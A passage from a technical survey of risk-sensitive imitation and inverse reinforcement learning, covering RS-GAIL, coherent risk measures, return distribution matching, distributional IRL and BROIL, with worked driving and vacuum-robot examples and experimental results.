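Suppose a cautious driver always takes the safe road, which has a cost of 16 on every trip. The bridge road has a lower average cost (15), but its CVaR_0.9 of 60 exceeds the driver's CVaR_0.9 of 16, so the imitator has to take the safe road. If the driver always takes the bridge instead, the limit on the imitator's CVaR_0.9 rises to 60, and the imitator also takes the bridge because its average cost is lower.

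### From a limit to a training objective

The derivation starts by turning the limit into a penalty:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[C^π] − E[C^πE] + λ ( CVaR_α(C^π) − CVaR_α(C^πE) ) }

The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier. If the imitator's CVaR is above the limit, raising λ makes the objective arbitrarily large, so no such policy can minimize it. If the CVaR is below the limit, the best λ is 0 and only expected cost matters. For the cautious driver's imitator, taking the bridge lowers expected cost by 1 but raises CVaR by 44, so any λ above 1/44 (about 0.023) makes the safe road better.

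Lacotte and colleagues note that the expert's policy solves this problem. This is true only if no other policy with an equally good tail has a lower average cost, which their argument assumes.

The imitator does not know the cost function, so the next step is to compare the imitator with the expert under the candidate cost function f that makes the imitator look worst. Lacotte and colleagues also move the maximisation over λ to the outside, which lets them train a policy for one value of λ at a time. This relaxed problem can have a different solution from the original.

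Finally, they add GAIL's entropy term and a regulariser ψ(f), which is a penalty on candidate cost functions. With M(Z) = E[Z] + λ CVaR_α(Z), the RS-GAIL objective is

max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of { −H(π) + max over f of [ M(C_f^π) − M(C_f^πE) − ψ(f) ] }

where C_f is the cost of a run under f. Setting λ to 0 gives the risk-neutral problem from which GAIL starts.

The regulariser keeps the search over cost functions from overfitting a finite set of demonstrations. It also stops the search from inflating any small gap without limit by scaling up f, since multiplying f by 10 multiplies both the mean and the CVaR by 10.

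The choice of ψ determines how RS-GAIL measures the difference between imitator and expert. In the Jensen-Shannon version, ψ is infinite unless f is negative everywhere. For negative f it equals M(G_f^πE) − M(C_f^πE), where G_f adds up −log(1 − e^f) over a run. The two M(C_f^πE) terms in the objective then cancel. Substituting f = log D, where D is a discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1, leaves

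max over D of { M(Σ_t γ^t log D) for the imitator's runs − M(−Σ_t γ^t log(1 − D)) for the expert's runs }

GAIL's discriminator objective contains the same two logarithms but takes plain averages of them.

The Wasserstein version allows only cost functions f whose values at any two state-action pairs differ by no more than the distance between the pairs. It sets ψ to zero for these functions and to infinity for all others, and uses f itself as the discriminator.

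### Distorted occupancy measures

CVaR is an ordinary average over reweighted runs. Give each run τ a weight ζ(τ) between 0 and 1/(1 − α), so that the average weight is 1. CVaR is the highest expected cost that any such weighting can produce:

CVaR_α(C) = max over ζ of E[ζ(τ) C(τ)]

The maximum gives the worst 1 − α share of runs the full weight of 1/(1 − α) and all other runs zero. M also includes the plain mean, so it weights each run by 1 + λζ(τ), which Lacotte and colleagues divide by 1 + λ to keep the average weight at 1. With α = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, each run in the tail counts as 1.78 runs and every other run as 0.67.

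Counting how often the reweighted runs visit each state-action pair gives a distorted occupancy measure. A policy has only one ordinary occupancy measure, but it has a whole set of distorted ones, because each permitted weighting produces its own. Let 𝒟(π) be this set for policy π. Lacotte and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the maximisation over D in the Jensen-Shannon version equals

(1 + λ) × max over d in 𝒟(π), min over d′ in 𝒟(π_E) of D_JS(d, d′)

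where D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For each reweighting of the imitator's runs, the formula finds the reweighting of the expert's runs that comes closest. The loss is the largest gap that remains. RAIL's equivalent is

(1 + λ) × max over d in 𝒟(π) of D_JS(d, ρ_πE)

which compares every reweighting of the imitator's runs with the expert's ordinary occupancy measure ρ_πE.

If the expert is the driver who takes a harmless side road on 5% of trips, RAIL pushes even an exact copy of the expert away from that road. RS-GAIL gives the expert's side-road trips the same extra weight as the copy's, so its best discriminator outputs 0.5 for both roads and doesn't push the copy to change. In general, a perfect copy of the expert has zero loss under RS-GAIL but usually a positive loss under RAIL.

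RS-GAIL can also detect differences that GAIL misses. In the two-stage task, the GAIL imitator matches the expert's ordinary occupancy measure exactly but takes the costly action twice in a quarter of its runs. At α = 0.75, CVaR counts only those runs. No reweighting of the expert's runs can reproduce that pattern, so RS-GAIL's loss is positive.

Training may be unable to remove the difference even when it is detected, because this expert has to remember its first choice and RS-GAIL's policies depend only on the current state. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) raise this as a general objection to both RS-GAIL and RAIL in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*.

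The objective penalises an imitator for having a heavier tail than the expert, but not for having a thinner one, as long as reweighting the expert's runs can reproduce its behaviour. For example, if the expert tossed a coin in each stage and the imitator took the costly action exactly once per run, the loss would be zero.

### How large the tail gap can be

Lacotte and colleagues justify the new objective with a theorem about ordinary occupancy matching. Consider every environment and imitator for which the imitator's occupancy measure is within Wasserstein distance δ of the expert's, and every cost function that meets the smoothness condition above. If Δ is the largest possible amount by which the imitator's CVaR exceeds the expert's, then

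Δ ≥ δ / (1 − α)

The bound is ten times δ at α = 0.9 and 100 times δ at α = 0.99.

The proof has two steps:

1. If the imitator's distribution over whole runs is within δ of the expert's, their occupancy measures are also within δ. Considering only such cases can therefore lower the largest gap but not raise it.
2. Within these cases, a 2013 theorem by Pichler shows that the CVaR gap can reach δ/(1 − α).

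The bound gives only a minimum for the worst-case CVaR gap, and the actual gap can be much larger. Suppose the first action in the two-stage task leaves a robot in one of two positions a small distance η apart. The expert uses its position to tell which action it took, while the imitator ignores its position. Their occupancy measures are then within η/2 of each other, but the imitator's CVaR_0.9 is still 20 and the expert's is 10. As η shrinks, the ratio of the CVaR gap to the occupancy distance grows without limit.

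Lazzati and Metelli prove that matching the distribution of total reward does limit the difference in CVaR. If the expert's and imitator's distributions are within Wasserstein distance ε, their CVaRs differ by at most ε/(1 − α).

### Training with two tails

The Jensen-Shannon version repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the imitator's and the expert's runs with the discriminator, and estimate a separate VaR for each group.
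3. Adjust the discriminator to increase the objective. Runs in either tail have a weight of 1 + λ/(1 − α), and all other runs have a weight of 1.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce M for its own runs, with the entropy term included.

The policy step has the same form as RAIL's, so the expert's tail influences the policy only through the discriminator. The expert runs with the largest weights are those the discriminator scores as least typical of the expert. As in RAIL, these are not necessarily the runs with the highest true cost.

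In theory, λ rises until the imitator meets the limit. In practice, Lacotte and colleagues search over a few fixed values of λ, which turns the limit into a penalty. With λ = 0.05, lowering the mean by 1 offsets raising the CVaR by 20. The algorithm also cannot check the limit directly, because it never observes the true cost.

### Experiments with added noise

Lacotte and colleagues tested RS-GAIL on the same noisy versions of CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and Walker that they used to compare RAIL with GAIL, again with α = 0.7.

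In CartPole, the noise gave one in five pushes in a given direction between zero and eight times the normal force. In Pendulum, it multiplied the torque by a random factor of at least 1 a fifth of the time. The researchers trained the experts for these two tasks to reduce CVaR, so the demonstrations came from policies that had learned to deal with the noise.

The experts for Hopper and Walker learned on noise-free versions of the tasks. The researchers then recorded 500 runs from each expert, sorted the state-action pairs into 15 clusters, and multiplied each step's cost by a random number that tended to be larger in rarely visited clusters. On Hopper, the average multiplier is about 1.1 in a cluster containing a quarter of the expert's pairs and about 2.7 in one containing 1%. Most steps in these tasks have a negative cost, which is a reward, so the noise makes rewards in unfamiliar situations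 larger on average and less predictable. The experts never faced this trade-off in training, so any caution in their behaviour comes from how the researchers designed the noise.

The clearest improvement was on CartPole, where RS-GAIL's CVaR_0.7 was −208 ± 17, compared with −163 ± 19 for RAIL. RS-GAIL closed just over half the gap between GAIL (−109) and the expert (−294).

The next table shows the combined objective, which is the mean plus λ times CVaR_0.7. Lower values are better. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average of the last 100 policies in each training run.

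| Task | λ | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.5 | −479 | −350 ± 31 | −398 ± 11 | −425 ± 11 |
| Pendulum | 0.5 | 362 | 1656 ± 63 | 1973 ± 106 | 1616 ± 109 |
| Hopper | 0.05 | −6375 | −5673 ± 202 | −5895 ± 231 | −5882 ± 209 |
| Walker | 0.05 | −7973 | −6809 ± 269 | −7194 ± 251 | −7226 ± 239 |

Comparing RAIL with RS-GAIL is the best test of whether the expert's tail matters, because both methods used the same pre-training and update schedule. GAIL used a different schedule, with three policy updates per discriminator update instead of one. RS-GAIL clearly beat RAIL on CartPole and Pendulum, where λ was 0.5. The two performed similarly on Hopper and Walker, where λ was only 0.05 and their objectives were therefore almost the same. These latter results are weak evidence of how RS-GAIL would perform with more weight on the tail.

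On Pendulum, no method came near the expert. RS-GAIL's CVaR was 1419 ± 58, compared with 401 for the expert and 1812 for a random policy, and its combined objective was no better than GAIL's given the intervals. Lacotte and colleagues suggest that more training and tuning could close the gap. RS-GAIL's CVaR was also worse than the expert's on the other three tasks, so its average policy never met the limit that motivates the method.

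The results look better when the researchers average only the ten best of the last 100 policies. RS-GAIL then matched the expert's CVaR on Hopper (−5595 ± 83 against −5590) and Walker (−6451 ± 129 against −6440). On CartPole it reached −278 ± 8, better than both GAIL and RAIL. On Pendulum, its CVaR of 1175 ± 85 was still almost three times the expert's. The researchers chose a different set of ten policies for each measure, so the policies with a good mean may not be the ones with a good CVaR.

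Lacotte and colleagues conclude that RS-GAIL performed best on the risk-sensitive measures. But on Hopper, RAIL was slightly ahead on the combined objective in both sets of results, though by much less than the margin of error.

They report results for the Wasserstein version only on CartPole, where it did much worse. Its CVaR was −59 ± 27, compared with −30 ± 14 for a Wasserstein version of GAIL. For the ten best policies, the figures were −149 ± 31 and −60 ± 17. Taking the expert's tail into account seems to have helped again, although the baseline was much weaker. The researchers suspect the networks were too small, since they enforced the smoothness condition by keeping every weight between −0.05 and 0.05. They expect the Wasserstein version to do better on more complex tasks but did not test this.

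### When the expert's tail is the wrong target

Copying the expert's tail risk makes sense when the developer wants to reproduce the expert's attitude to risk, as with a careful surgeon, but it is a poor aim when the expert is reckless. The 2019 paper *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* notes a similar weakness in GAIL, which learns a non-optimal policy from non-optimal demonstrations. RS-GAIL depends on the expert's tail risk in the same way.

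In principle, the imitator could be safer than a reckless expert, because the expert's CVaR is only an upper limit on the imitator's. But the cost function is unknown, which leaves the imitator much less room to differ from the expert. Suppose a driver always takes the bridge. One candidate cost function assigns a cost to the safe road and none to the bridge. Under that function, an imitator that ever takes the safe road does worse than the driver, so RS-GAIL penalises it. We cannot tell from the recorded choices alone whether the driver was accepting a danger or avoiding one.

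RAIL helps with a reckless expert only if the reckless behaviour is rare. If a driver speeds on 5% of trips, RAIL tends to make speeding rarer, while RS-GAIL tends to preserve it. If the driver speeds on every trip, both methods copy the speeding, because slower driving would differ from the demonstrations.

An expert can also be too cautious for the developer's purposes, or too skilled for the imitator to match. For example, a surgeon may recover from slips that a robot cannot. If no available policy can meet the surgeon's CVaR, the exact problem has no solution, and a heavy penalty on the tail may worsen average performance without reaching the target.

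Lacotte and colleagues leave training an imitator to be deliberately more or less risk-averse than its expert to future work. A developer who knows the true cost function can already replace the expert's CVaR with a chosen limit, which gives an ordinary constrained decision problem.

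## Learning the expert's attitude to risk from its whole range of outcomes

RS-GAIL compares the imitator with the expert at a single CVaR level, which the developer chooses in advance. The expert may care about a different part of the cost distribution, or may weigh bad outcomes in a way that no single CVaR describes. Some researchers therefore infer how the expert weighs risk from its choices, while others compare whole distributions of outcomes.

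### Coherent risk measures

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert minimises expected cost. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) instead infer a risk measure as well as a cost function, extending a method that Majumdar, Singh and others published earlier that year. A risk measure ρ is a rule that turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number, and the expert chooses the action for which that number is lowest. The mean, VaR and CVaR are risk measures.

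Singh and colleagues assume that the expert's risk measure is coherent, which means that it satisfies four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if Z never costs more than Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed cost a raises the risk by exactly a, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by k ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by k, so ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z).
- Subadditivity: the risk of a combined cost is never more than the sum of the separate risks, so ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

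CVaR meets all four conditions, but VaR fails the last one. The VaR_0.95 of one bridge trip is 10, so the last condition requires the VaR_0.95 of two trips' combined cost to be at most 20. But two independent trips both avoid an accident only 90.25% of the time, so it is 120.

A theorem from finance shows that every coherent risk measure is a worst-case average:

ρ(Z) = max over q in 𝒫 of E_q[Z]

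The risk envelope 𝒫 is a set of probability distributions over the possible outcomes. The expert acts as if the least favourable distribution in 𝒫 were the true one. ρ is the mean cost if 𝒫 contains only the true distribution, and the highest possible cost if 𝒫 contains every distribution. For CVaR_0.9, the envelope contains the reweightings described for RS-GAIL, which can raise the bridge's accident probability from 0.05 to 0.5.

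### Inferring the envelope from choices

Each choice the expert makes rules out some envelopes. Suppose an observer knows the costs of both roads, and let h be the highest accident probability in the driver's envelope. The driver assigns a cost of 10 + 100h to the bridge and 16 to the safe road. If the driver takes the bridge, h is at most 0.06, and if the driver takes the safe road, h is at least 0.06.

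Singh and colleagues apply this idea to continuous actions, such as how hard to brake. They start with every possible distribution. For each demonstration, they solve a linear program based on the conditions that an optimal action must satisfy, and use the result to remove distributions that cannot belong to the envelope. The remaining set always contains the true envelope. They prove that this set eventually predicts the expert's actions exactly if the costs are strictly convex in the action and the demonstrations densely cover the relevant states. In a simulated system with three possible disturbances and known costs, the method closely recovered the envelope from about 20 demonstrations.

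The cost function can also be unknown, as long as it is a weighted sum of known features. The conditions then contain products of unknown weights and unknown probabilities. Singh and colleagues replace each product with a single variable, which keeps the problem linear, and then approximately separate the weights from the probabilities.

Tasks with several decisions are harder. Singh and colleagues apply the risk measure at each stage, as in ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂)), so that the expert's judgements stay consistent over time. This can give a much higher risk than applying the measure once to the total cost. For two independent bridge trips, the CVaR_0.95 of the total cost is 125, but the stage-by-stage value is 110 + 110 = 220.

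The observer also cannot see how the expert would have responded to events that did not happen, which makes the exact method intractable over several stages. Singh and colleagues therefore choose the directions of the envelope's faces in advance, then estimate the position of each face and the cost weights by maximum likelihood, assuming that the expert usually prefers lower-risk actions.

### The driving study

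Ten people used a driving simulator to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly continued as before, accelerated or braked (probability 0.3 each), or changed lanes (probability 0.1). The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data.

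Singh and colleagues compared their risk-sensitive model with one that assumes drivers minimise expected cost. The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for all ten participants, reducing the prediction error by 2.6% to 22.0%, or about 11% on average.

The largest improvement was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. This driver's inferred envelope put the probability of the leading car braking at roughly 0.5 to 0.85, when it was actually 0.3. The smallest improvement was for a driver who stayed about three car lengths behind and whose envelope showed no clear bias. For the cautious driver, the risk-sensitive model made its worst errors when the cars were far apart. In one close encounter, it correctly predicted that the driver would brake, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would move even closer.

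These results show that the model predicts behaviour better, but not why the drivers behaved as they did. Someone who keeps a long distance may dislike risk, or may believe that the leading car brakes more often than it does. The cautious driver's range of 0.5 to 0.85 excludes the true probability, which is consistent with a mistaken belief. If the driver is mistaken, a robot that copies the driver would be copying an error instead of a preference.

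Singh and colleagues also argue that adjusting the cost function alone cannot explain such behaviour, citing the "extremely similar" cost weights that the two models inferred for the cautious driver. Three of the four weights they list were close, but the weight on coming within collision distance was 0.092 in the risk-sensitive model and 0.047 in the other. The risk measure was therefore not the only important difference between the models.

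Some attitudes to risk also fall outside the coherent class. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a broader family:

ρ_h(Z) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of VaR_(1−u)(Z) dh(u)

The function h sets how much weight each part of the cost distribution receives, and some weights can be negative. The family includes the mean, CVaR, VaR and measures of spread. The algorithm asks a person to choose between two gambles at a time and uses each choice to update the probabilities of a finite list of candidate measures. For example, suppose the candidates are the mean and CVaR_0.9, equally likely at first, and each answer independently has an 80% chance of matching the person's true preference. Choosing the safe road over the bridge raises the probability of CVaR_0.9 to 0.8, and making the same choice again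 raises it to 0.94.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the algorithm converges exponentially fast in the number of questions. But the algorithm relies on choosing informative questions, and a developer with a fixed set of recordings cannot ask any.

### Why past outcomes matter

Even after an imitator has learned the expert's attitude to risk, its actions may need to depend on what has already happened in the run. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned €1,000, but to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. The current state is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on that state cannot reproduce the difference.

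In this model, the expert maximises E[U(G)], where G is the total reward of a run and U is an increasing utility function. A concave U, which gives less value to each additional euro, makes the expert risk-averse. Suppose U is the square root, and the expert must choose between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 half the time and nothing otherwise. For an expert who starts with nothing, the certain €50 has an expected utility of 7.07 and the gamble 6.12. For one who starts with €1,000, the gamble is slightly better, at 32.77 against 32.40.

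Many utility functions can explain the same demonstrations, and some predict different behaviour in a new environment. Demonstrations from several environments help narrow the choice. If the environment is deterministic, the best policy is the same for every increasing utility function, so an optimal expert's attitude to risk cannot be inferred from its demonstrations.

In their later work on return distribution matching, Lazzati and Metelli prove that a memoryless policy can miss the expert's return distribution by a wide margin over only three steps. Their example uses rewards, so higher is better. The agent first takes one of two equally likely paths, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Both paths lead to the same final state, where the agent can take another reward of 1 or decline it. The expert takes it only if the first reward was 0, so its total is always 1.

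A memoryless policy must take the final reward with the same probability p on both paths. Its total reward is 2 with probability p/2, 0 with probability (1 − p)/2, and 1 otherwise. Whatever the value of p, half of its runs miss the expert's total by 1, so the Wasserstein distance between the policy's distribution of totals and the expert's is 0.5. This distance is the smallest average shift in outcomes that would turn one distribution into the other.

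Adding the running total to the state solves the problem, because the policy can then see whether it has already received a reward. More generally, let g be the reward collected before step t. Lazzati and Metelli define the policy

π(a | s, g, t) = P_E(s_t = s, g_t = g, a_t = a) / P_E(s_t = s, g_t = g)

where P_E is a probability under the expert's behaviour. The policy averages the expert's choices over all histories that have the same state, step and running total. They prove that it has exactly the same distribution of total reward as the expert, even if the expert used other details of the past.

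The proof works because the new policy visits each combination of state, running total and action as often as the expert does. At the last step, that combination determines the total for the whole run, so matching occupancy measures reproduces the full distribution of totals when the state includes the running total. Matching them can miss the tail if the state omits the past.

To calculate the running total, the imitator must know the reward function. The number of possible totals can also grow exponentially with the length of the run. Lazzati and Metelli limit this number by rounding each reward to a multiple of θ. For a task with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, this leaves about H/θ possible totals and adds an error of at most Hθ to the Wasserstein distance. With five steps and θ = 0.05, there are about 100 totals and the error is at most 0.25.

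### Matching the whole distribution

Return distribution matching chooses the policy whose distribution of total reward is closest to the expert's in Wasserstein distance. This distance bounds the difference in CVaR at every level, and the difference in variance is at most 4H times the distance.

The choice of distance affects how many demonstrations the learner needs. Total variation, a common alternative, treats two totals as completely different even if they are almost equal. Lazzati and Metelli construct a task with S states and H steps in which no algorithm can achieve an expected total variation distance below about 0.18 with only (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations. With 11 states and six steps, this is 99,999 demonstrations.

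The two algorithms proposed for the Wasserstein distance both require the expert's reward function. One of them, RS-BC, is behavioural cloning with the rounded running total of reward added to the state. It counts how often the expert took each action for each combination of step, state and running total, and needs no access to the environment.

RS-KT also requires the environment's transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's distribution of total reward from the demonstrations, then solves a linear program to find the policy whose distribution is closest. To reach an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the following numbers of demonstrations are sufficient:

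RS-BC: Õ( S H⁶ ln(1/δ) (A + ln(1/δ)) / ε³ )

RS-KT: O( H² ln(1/δ) / ε² )

A is the number of actions, and Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies the bound for RS-BC by about eight and the bound for RS-KT by four. Lazzati and Metelli do not prove that either algorithm needs this many.

The RS-KT bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, because the algorithm has to estimate the distribution of only one quantity, the total reward. But RS-KT can match the expert's total rewards while behaving quite differently, so it may lose anything the expert cared about that the reward function leaves out.

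Lazzati and Metelli tested the algorithms on 50 randomly generated problems with two states, two actions and five steps. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's distribution, so lower is better.

| Expert | Demonstrations | RS-BC | RS-KT | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the past | 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| Uses the past | 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 |
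| Uses the past | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Memoryless | 20 | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Memoryless | 300 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Memoryless | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

When the expert's choices depended on the past, more data barely helped ordinary cloning after the first few hundred demonstrations, because the cloned policy could not represent the expert's behaviour however much data it had. When the expert was memoryless, cloning did best at every sample size because it had fewer quantities to estimate. Adding the running total therefore makes sense only if there is reason to think the expert responds to it.

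The practical importance of the remaining error is less clear. Total reward in these problems can range from 0 to 5, so an average error of 0.068 is small, although the error varied widely between problems. The experts were randomly generated rather than trained to avoid risk, so the test does not show how much a memoryless clone of a cautious expert would lose. The gap between the methods was larger in problems with 20 steps.

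Coarse rounding can remove the advantage. With θ = 0.5 and 10,000 demonstrations, RS-KT's error rose to 0.106, worse than ordinary cloning's, while RS-BC's rose only to 0.022. RS-BC performs poorly on large problems. With 300 states and five actions, its error was still 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations, compared with 0.174 for ordinary cloning. RS-KT's estimate of the expert's distribution had an error of only 0.008, but the researchers did not run the full algorithm because its linear program would have been too slow.

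Both algorithms work only for small, discrete problems, and Lazzati and Metelli did not test them on real-world data. Their results for an unknown reward are mainly theoretical. About SAH³/ε² demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the expert's distribution under every possible reward function at once, but they have no practical algorithm for finding a policy that matches all of these distributions.

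### Ranking distributions when the reward is unknown

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) learn an unknown reward from fixed recordings, including in tasks with continuous states and actions. They treat the reward for each state-action pair as random and infer its distribution instead of a single value. Their criterion is first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution of total reward dominates another if a total drawn from it is no more likely to fall below any given threshold. Everyone who prefers more reward to less then considers it at least as good, whatever their attitude to risk.

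The dominance loss measures how far the expert falls short of dominating the learner:

L = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ( Q_π(v) − Q_E(v) )⁺ dv

Q_π(v) and Q_E(v) are the learner's and the expert's total rewards at quantile v. The loss counts only the quantiles at which the learner does better than the expert.

Suppose the expert always takes the safe road, at a cost of 16, and the learner always takes the bridge. The learner's cost is 6 lower on 95% of trips and 94 higher on the 5% with accidents. The dominance loss is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. The Wasserstein distance also includes the accidents, which add 0.05 × 94 = 4.7, for a total of 10.4. If the two drivers swap roads, the Wasserstein distance stays at 10.4 but the dominance loss falls to 4.7.

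A distance can therefore show whether an imitator has copied the expert, but not which of the two did better. Wu and colleagues need a ranking because inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that ranks the expert above the learner. But a ranking alone would be a poor test of imitation, since the dominance loss is zero even if the learner is much worse than the expert at every quantile.

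Training repeats four steps:

1. Sample rewards from the current reward model for the expert's actions and the learner's actions, and add them up to get total rewards.
2. Update a critic, a neural network that estimates the quantiles of the learner's future reward.
3. Adjust the policy to improve a chosen risk measure of that reward, with an entropy term as in GAIL.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the dominance loss while keeping it close to a prior distribution.

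Wu and colleagues use a fixed risk measure in step 3, CVaR_0.95 in the main experiments, because optimising the dominance objective directly is intractable. The designer therefore chooses the imitator's attitude to risk, whereas Singh and colleagues infer it from the expert's behaviour.

The learner's attitude to risk affects the inferred reward as well as the policy. Suppose a driver takes the safe road to avoid accidents, while the learner takes the bridge. The driver does not dominate the learner under the driver's true costs, and the dominance loss is 5.7. The loss would be zero under a false cost function that gave the bridge a higher cost on every trip. A risk-neutral learner would keep preferring the bridge, which would push the reward model towards that false cost function. A learner that minimises CVaR_0.95 also prefers the safe road under the true costs, so its choice no longer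 conflicts with the driver's.

The same issue arises in a test on a small grid, where a cautious expert chose between a goal with a reliable reward and one with a random reward. The expert went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations, and the method correctly inferred that the other goal's reward was more variable. But a lower average reward would also explain the expert's choice, so the inference depends on the assumption of risk aversion. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations alone do not identify a unique reward.

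### Average scores and missing tail measures

Wu and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robots with random penalties. HalfCheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit. Hopper had a 10% chance of losing 50 points at each step when it tilted too far, and Walker2d had the same chance of losing 30. The researchers trained experts to reduce CVaR and gave each imitator ten demonstrations. The table shows average total reward over five random seeds.

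| Task | Distributional method | Behavioural cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3469 ± 59 | 2828 ± 281 | 3540 ± 44 |
| Hopper | 886 ± 1 | 346 ± 1 | 892 ± 3 |
| Walker2d | 1526 ± 148 | 1321 ± 26 | 1478 ± 200 |

The method came close to the expert's average on all three tasks and was far better than cloning on Hopper. However, Wu and colleagues do not report CVaR or VaR for any of the trained policies. Their only evidence about the tail comes from HalfCheetah, where the distribution of total reward inferred by the method matched the expert's quantiles and higher moments much better than did that of a Bayesian method that matches only the mean. They did not make this comparison with cloning, or with any method on Hopper or Walker2d, so the size of any improvement in the worst runs is unknown.

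The HalfCheetah scores are also inconsistent. The appendix gives the method's score with ten demonstrations as 3539.74 ± 44.26, but the main results give it as 3469 ± 59. The appendix figure matches the expert's score in the main results, so one of the entries is probably a mistake, although the difference is only about 2%.

The choice of risk measure made a much larger difference. On HalfCheetah, the average reward was 3540 when the policy optimised the worst 5% of outcomes. It fell to 2851 ± 690, about the same as ordinary cloning, when the policy optimised the worst 90%, which is almost risk-neutral. A strongly risk-seeking measure averaged only 445. A developer who misjudges the expert's attitude to risk could therefore lose the method's whole advantage.

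The learner also has limited information about its own failures. The recordings contain states and actions but no rewards, so the method can infer penalties only from how the expert avoids them. During training, the method evaluates the learner's actions in states the expert visited. If the learner would drift into unfamiliar states and fall, the method's estimate of the tail may not include those states.

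Finally, the policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot copy an expert that becomes more or less cautious as its total reward so far changes. The convergence proof does not resolve this. It applies the risk measure stage by stage, while the critic used in practice estimates the distribution of the whole remaining reward. These two approaches can give very different values for the same risk, as in the example of the two bridge trips.

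## Caution when the demonstrator's goal is uncertain

RAIL, RS-GAIL and the distribution-matching methods mainly address outcome risk, the chance variation in a run's cost. An imitator may also be unsure what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) describe two machines in situations their demonstrations didn't cover, a vacuum robot on an unfamiliar floor pattern and a self-driving car with an unfamiliar object in the road ahead. They argue that the car should slow down or change lanes, while the robot needs less caution because a mistake would do less harm.

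Reward uncertainty differs from outcome risk when a machine repeats the same task. A car that might skid on a wet road finishes most trips safely and a few badly, but a vacuum robot that crosses a rug its owner wanted it to avoid makes a mistake on every crossing. The crossings may all be equally bad, so a CVaR taken across runs doesn't reveal the problem.

### Why demonstrations leave the goal open

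Many cost functions can explain the same behaviour. A function that assigns zero to everything makes every policy optimal, and multiplying a cost function by ten does not change the best policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore calls inverse reinforcement learning "inherently ill-posed". *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that this ambiguity remains even with unlimited demonstrations, and that a limited set adds uncertainty.

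Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to each candidate cost function instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior distribution and usually assumes that the demonstrator prefers lower-cost actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

P(a | s, c) = exp(−βQ_c(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(−βQ_c(s, a′))

Q_c(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a and then acting optimally under candidate c. The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses low-cost actions. Each candidate's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the demonstrated actions.

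Suppose two candidates start with equal probability and β is 2. Under the first, the demonstrated action costs 1 less than the only alternative, while under the second both actions cost the same. The demonstrator's choice then has probability 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second, so a single demonstration raises the first candidate's probability from 0.5 to 0.64. But if the candidates differ only in how they treat a rug that had no bearing on the demonstrator's choices, the data leave their relative probabilities as they were in the prior.

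Earlier methods usually optimised for either the average candidate or the worst one. Minimising the average cost over the posterior is the same as minimising a single averaged cost function, so many small reductions in cost can outweigh a slight chance of disaster. Worst-case methods include LPAL, a linear programming algorithm by Syed and colleagues, and inverse reward design, which treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. Brown and colleagues object that such methods can be far too cautious. For example, a robot might avoid all red flooring because it could be lava.

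### BROIL

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, lets the developer choose a point between these extremes. Let J(π, c) be the expected trajectory cost of policy π under candidate c. The paper maximises rewards, but the equivalent problem in costs is

min over π of { λ E_c[J(π, c)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[J(π, c)] }

The mean and the CVaR are both taken across the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The weight on the mean is λ, so a lower λ makes the policy more cautious.

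BROIL does not account for outcome risk because J already averages over chance events. If a driver's cost function were known exactly, BROIL would choose the bridge road over the safe road at any λ, because the bridge road has a lower expected cost.

Suppose a vacuum robot can cross an unfamiliar rug or go around it, and its posterior contains three candidates:

| Candidate | Probability | Cost of crossing | Cost of going around |
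|---|---|---|---|
| The rug is like any other floor | 0.90 | 4 | 10 |
| Crossing marks the rug | 0.08 | 24 | 10 |
| Crossing ruins the rug | 0.02 | 104 | 10 |

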